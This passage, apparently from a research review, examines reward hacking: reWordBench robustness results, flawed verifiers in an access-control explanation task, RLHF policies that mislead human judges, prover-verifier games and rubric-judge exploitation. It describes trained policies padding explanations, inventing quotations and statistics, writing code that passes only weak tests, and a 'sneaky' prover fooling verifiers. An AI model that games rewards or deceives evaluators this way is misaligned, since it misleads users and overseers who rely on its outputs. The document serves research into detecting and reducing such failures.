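where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ is 10. The second term penalises the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Results on reWordBench were:

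| Domain | Accuracy on rewritten pairs, ordinary training | Accuracy on rewritten pairs, with the remedy | Drop from original pairs, ordinary training | Drop from original pairs, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3% | 82.6% | 15.3 points | 7.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 54.1% | 57.7% | 16.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Safety | 75.3% | 73.1% | 9.2 points | 5.8 points |
| Math and code | 65.9% | 69.1% | 20.7 points | 15.8 points |

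Although the training data contained no explicit math or code, the drop in accuracy from original to rewritten pairs shrank by about a quarter in those domains, compared with half in chat. Some of the apparent improvement in math and code comes from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the original pairs fell from 86.6% to 84.9%. Accuracy on the rewritten pairs is the safer figure, and it rose by 3.2 points. The drop under paraphrasing grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, so the benefit in math and code came entirely from other kinds of rewrite.

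A language model judge preferred the improved reward model's results in up to 59% of comparisons, which covered best-of-64 selection and policies trained on the selected responses. This is useful evidence for chat, but without an answer check it doesn't show whether the reward model became harder to exploit in math. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used reWordBench to compare another remedy, CROME, with two alternatives.

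This evidence concerns transfer from chat to math, but a researcher who develops remedies in math needs evidence of transfer from math to chat. Many of the remedies that worked in math can't be used in chat. PAPO needs an answer check to decide which solutions the judge may reward, and the most successful mixed runs by Cheng and colleagues needed exact rewards on a tenth of the problems. Clip and Delta correct a sum of step scores, and most chat reward models don't produce step scores. KL penalties, gradient regularisation and ensembles need no answer key, so they can be used in chat unchanged, but they may not work as well there. This is a particular concern for ensembles, whose members may all have learned to favour longer responses from the same human preferences.

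### An experiment to test whether rankings transfer

None of these experiments measures how far the same reward models give way under heavy optimisation in both domains. One that did could run as follows:

1. **Build varied reward models.** Train 48 of them, from six base models, four sets of preference data and two amounts of data. Choose a starting policy from a family outside the six, so that no reward model benefits from shared ancestry.
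2. **Optimise in both domains.** Train one policy on math problems and another on chat prompts against each reward model, by PPO without a KL penalty. Repeat everything with a second random seed, for 192 runs in total.
3. **Compare moderate with heavy optimisation.** Save each policy at the same two values of KL divergence. In math, record the change in accuracy between them. In chat, have people compare responses from the two checkpoints without knowing which is which.
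4. **Correlate the two results across reward models.** A high correlation means that the reward models that hold up in math also hold up in chat.

How many reward models this takes depends on what would count as success. Suppose a ranking from math is worth using only if the true correlation $\rho$ is above 0.5, and that it is really 0.8. For an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% level, the experiment needs about

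$$3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.8) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.5)}\right)^2 = 29$$

reward models, if it measures every policy perfectly. Noise in the measurements weakens the correlation. If 10% of the variation between reward models is noise in each domain, both correlations shrink by a factor of 0.9, to 0.72 and 0.45, and the number rises to 47. With 20% noise it is 73. An experiment with nine reward models, as in PPE, has an 80% chance of detecting any correlation at all only if the true value is at least about 0.82.

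The experiment would take a lot of computing and many human votes, but it is feasible. The 4-billion-parameter runs by Yin and colleagues took about three hours each on eight graphics processors. Runs five times as long would need about 23,000 processor-hours in total, plus the time to train the reward models. With 500 votes for each reward model, people would cast 24,000 votes, twice as many as in PPE. The standard error of each win rate would be about 2.2 points. If win rates differ between reward models with a standard deviation of 7 points, noise from voting would make up about 10% of the variance. Differences between random seeds would add more noise.

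The researchers should also record each reward model's accuracy on ordinary fixed pairs and its base model's ability to solve math problems. If the correlation disappears after adjusting for these two measures, general ability explains why some reward models resist exploitation in both domains, and a developer could choose between reward models with a test that takes much less compute.

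## Tasks between math and chat where part of the truth can be computed

In a chat experiment like the one above, people's votes have to serve as the true reward, but people may be swayed by the same features that mislead a reward model. In a few other free-text tasks, a program or an answer key can establish part of the truth, so researchers can count how often a reward model or a human reader is wrong.

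### An exact score for explanations

One such task is the access-control task that Arunkumar and colleagues used to audit flawed verifiers. Its rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute every decision. The policy receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

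The program can also compute the reasons for each decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. For example, if the only rule blocks requests that send personal data to a public address, the minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request is the personal data together with the public address.

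The true reward compares these reasons with the features that the explanation cites. Let $P$ be the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and let $R$ be the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. A fixed set of text patterns identifies the cited features, so no learned model takes part in the scoring. This gives an exact gold for the reasons behind a decision, whereas an answer check in math covers only the result. The researchers audited the text patterns with a language model but not with people.

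### Selection error, worked through

Researchers measure selection error by taking pairs of texts with known true rewards and counting how often the verifier prefers the worse one (a tie counts as half an error).

Here are four explanations of the blocked request. The sufficiency verifier scores how fully the cited features determine the decision. The score here is the share of possible values for the other features that would leave the decision unchanged. The outcome-only verifier checks only that the explanation names the right decision. Personal data and destination each have two possible values.

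| Features cited | True reward | Sufficiency score | Outcome-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data and destination | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Destination | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| User's role | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The four explanations make six pairs. The sufficiency verifier gives the padded explanation the same score as the perfect one, which counts as half an error. It also scores the padded explanation above the one that cites only the destination, which counts as a full error. It ranks the other four pairs correctly, so its selection error is 1.5/6, or 25%. The outcome-only verifier scores all four explanations the same, so its selection error is 50%. The sufficiency verifier overrates these explanations by 0.19 on average.

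### Training on each flawed verifier

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with each verifier, using group-relative advantages as in GRPO. They logged the true reward of every output but kept it out of training. Before this training, the policy averaged 0.731 on 96 explanations under rules that it had not trained on. Two results in a row come from two random seeds:

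| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Average overrating | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Scores $R$ without $P$ | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Randomly misreads citations | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
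| Noise, 15% | Randomly misreads citations | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Randomly misreads citations | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | Extracts the citations itself | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the proxy reward on the held-out explanations reached 0.940 in the first run while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on word count would have missed the change.

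The outcome-only reward reached its maximum almost at once, because nearly every explanation gave the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the explanations in the group got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score.

The coarse, stale and language-model verifiers did little or no harm, although the stale one scored explanations far too low. Group-relative training depends mostly on how explanations rank against one another, and these verifiers mostly preserved the ranking. The language-model result comes from a single run, and the model only identified the cited features. A judge that grades the whole explanation could have other weaknesses.

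Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss relative to the exact-reward runs as

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards in a group differed. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, $s$ = 0.209 and $u$ = 0.547 give a loss of 0.207, very close to the observed 0.204. The formula does worse for the outcome-only run, giving 0.07 when the loss was 0.16.

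The researchers conclude that developers who have to choose should prefer verifiers that score too low. The steeper slope supports this, but underrating isn't safe either, since the policy trained with 30% noise had a final score as low as the two trained on sufficiency. The clearer advantage of underrating is that the noisy verifier's average score was only 0.456 at the end of training, which would have alerted a developer, while the sufficiency verifier scored the explanations as nearly perfect.

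### What failed to replicate

The team repeated the experiment with different software and eight more configurations, including a second language model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency policies scored below the exact-reward policies in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses were smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs.

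Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision of the model or its trained part explained the difference. Longer training from a weak starting policy didn't produce the damage, but starting from a better Phi policy did and raised the loss from 0.017 to 0.087, perhaps because a policy needs some skill before it can exploit the verifier. Verifiers that overrate explanations again had the steeper slope, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

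A test on five real access policies exposed a weakness in the true reward itself. The model trained on sufficiency still padded its explanations, yet it had the highest average score of the six models tested, 0.779. Real policies often have only a few features, so citing them all lowers the score only a little. If two of three features matter, citing all three earns 0.8, while citing only one of the two earns 0.67. A true reward that is computed exactly can therefore still favour padding if its formula gives too little weight to precision. On nine other real policies used for training, the task was so easy that the exact-reward run skipped 85 of its 150 updates, and none of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage.

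For chat, these experiments are useful evidence that a policy can learn to pad its answers when the verifier rewards relevant content without penalising irrelevant content. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how much harm it does. The explanations are free text, but the exact score depends mainly on which of ten features they mention. Tone, clarity and differences in people's preferences do not affect the score. The experiments also used no policy with more than about 4 billion parameters.

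### When people judge answers with a known truth

The access-control task lacks an important feature of chat, which is human readers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used people as judges and compared their verdicts with known answers. (This is a different Wen from the one whose team flipped preference labels.) RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward that imitates human judgments.

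In the QuALITY task, the policy read a story, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had established the right answers. In the APPS task, the policy wrote programs. To count as right, a program had to pass the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The researchers trained the story policies with PPO on two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on chat preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which they chose to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which outputs came from the trained policy.

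| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. In the first row, the readers ended up less accurate than random guessing. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only questions that both the untrained and the trained policy got wrong when calculating the share of wrong outputs that readers accepted.

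The trained story policies supported wrong answers with invented quotations or statistics and argued consistently for one side, whereas the untrained policy sometimes contradicted itself. The program policy wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the students devised. One of its programs passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained policy's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full suite.

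In further runs with the exact reward, correctness improved, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the increase.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and questioned what the experiment shows. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut the stories so short that, as judged by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models couldn't recognise it either, because they didn't see the stories. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

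They then repeated the chat-preference run with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. When they kept the new model but went back to the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance. They report no reward hacking in that run, meaning that accuracy did not fall. A rising proxy reward with accuracy near chance may still indicate exploitation in the broader sense, but the policy's arguments could also have improved in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

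Wen and colleagues consider the missing information realistic, because people often can't check a long text. But their paper didn't mention that the information was missing, which affects how widely the result applies. The story experiment shows that a policy can become more persuasive when it is rewarded for arguments and has little chance of being right, but not that this happens when it could earn the reward by answering correctly. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers had also become more convincing.

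The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The reward in that experiment was a weak test suite, so the result is better evidence about people who check programs with a few tests than about learned reward models.

In both tasks, as in chat, people read the outputs under time pressure, but they don't make open-ended judgments of quality because every output counts as either right or wrong. The answer key also doesn't cover the argument, so a right answer supported by an invented quotation gets full marks.

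### Solutions written for a reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had people judge solutions to grade-school math problems, where a program can check the final answer. A model trained only for right answers was highly accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. This fits the exact-reward runs on stories, where the policy chose better answers but often failed to explain them convincingly.

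Their remedy is a game between a small verifier and a larger policy, called the prover. The prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and incorrect ones when it plays the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to predict correctness on a balanced mixture of earlier solutions, then train the prover against it.

Let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the role (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The prover's reward has to satisfy two conditions. A solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a higher $v$ must earn more. A simple rule that does both is

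$$r = q + \frac{v}{2}$$

In the baker's problem, the verifier gave the right solution A a score of 0.84 and the wrong solution B a score of 0.88. The helpful prover would get a reward of 1.42 for A and 0.44 for B, while the sneaky prover would get 0.42 for A and 1.44 for B. The verifier's mistake therefore can't make the helpful prover's reward higher for a wrong solution than for a right one. Similarly, in PAPO only right solutions can get reward from the judge.

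Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People's judgments of the helpful prover's solutions also became more accurate, while their judgments of the sneaky prover's became less accurate, though neither prover was trained on those judgments. The errors that fool a small language model therefore overlap with those that fool hurried readers. This overlap is encouraging for using models to study human judges, but it also suggests that a policy trained to exploit a reward model could mislead people as a side effect.

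The helpful prover wrote readable solutions but remained less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone. The method also depends on known answers, both to train the verifier and to set the prover's reward. In chat, nobody could label a sneaky response as wrong with the same confidence. Many chat responses are also too long for even a patient reader to check completely, unlike grade-school math solutions.

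### Rubric rewards

Tasks scored with rubrics are closer to ordinary chat. A rubric lists what a good response to a prompt should contain, and a language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If an answer about a medicine should name the dose (weight 3), warn about alcohol (weight 2) and say when to see a doctor (weight 1), one that does only the first two earns 5/6.

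Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with rubrics for medical and science questions. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different developers provided the reference judgment.

With the weak judge, the proxy reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. The researchers also took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. This exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

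The rate can also rise when the policy hasn't learned to exploit anything. Suppose that 600 criteria are unmet and the judge wrongly accepts a random 10% of them at each checkpoint. About 54 would newly gain false credit each time. If the policy truly meets 80 more criteria early in training, false credits make up 40% of the new credits. If it later meets only 30 more, they make up 64%. Random errors would not keep pushing up the judge's total reward, so the widening gap between the two rewards is better evidence of exploitation.

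Both judges wrongly credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, only implied the required content, or only touched on the topic. Each kind of mistake made up about a third of 53,447 false credits. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one.

The rubrics themselves caused a second problem. Even after training with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. These rubrics resemble the recall-only verifier in the access-control task because all their weights were positive and most of the gains came from criteria that require something to be present. A response scores higher by including more, and extra material is not penalized unless a criterion forbids it. The access-control experiment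 can demonstrate this mechanism with an exact gold, but with the rubrics, the evidence that padding caused the decline is only correlational.

The panel of three language models is the main weakness, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that it isn't ground truth. Its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but that comparison used responses to rubrics, not outputs optimised to fool a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because all three members must reject a criterion. That holds only if unanimous rejections are right, and all three models can make the same mistake. When judges with and without the rubric disagree, there is no answer key to show which is right.

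One of their diagnostics, which doesn't use the panel, has the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions and measures how much less likely the policy would be to write them without it. This difference shrinks as training teaches the policy the rubric's criteria. The diagnostic followed the panel's reward closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out because it takes the rubric as given.

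*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses a stronger judge from another model family as its reference, and likewise warns that this judge is not ground truth. As a remedy, it leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy never optimises against the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training. Both remedies address rewards that lack an answer key, so measuring how well they work involves the same uncertainty about the reference.

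Adding a known flaw reduces that uncertainty. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) insert chosen biases into a rubric judge and observe when the policy begins to exploit them. This is similar to injecting errors into an answer checker, but it works for open-ended text. It only shows when the policy starts exploiting biases that the researchers thought to insert, and the policy may also exploit others that the judge already had.

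Researchers can also use checkable tasks to train the judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge responses on tasks with verifiable rewards, then use its comparisons to train policies on math, physics and open-ended instructions. They report better results than with ordinary reward models in all three settings. The result on open-ended instructions supports the idea that judging skill carries over from checkable tasks. It doesn't show that resistance to exploitation carries over, because open-ended instructions have no exact reward that could reveal when the judge overrated a response.
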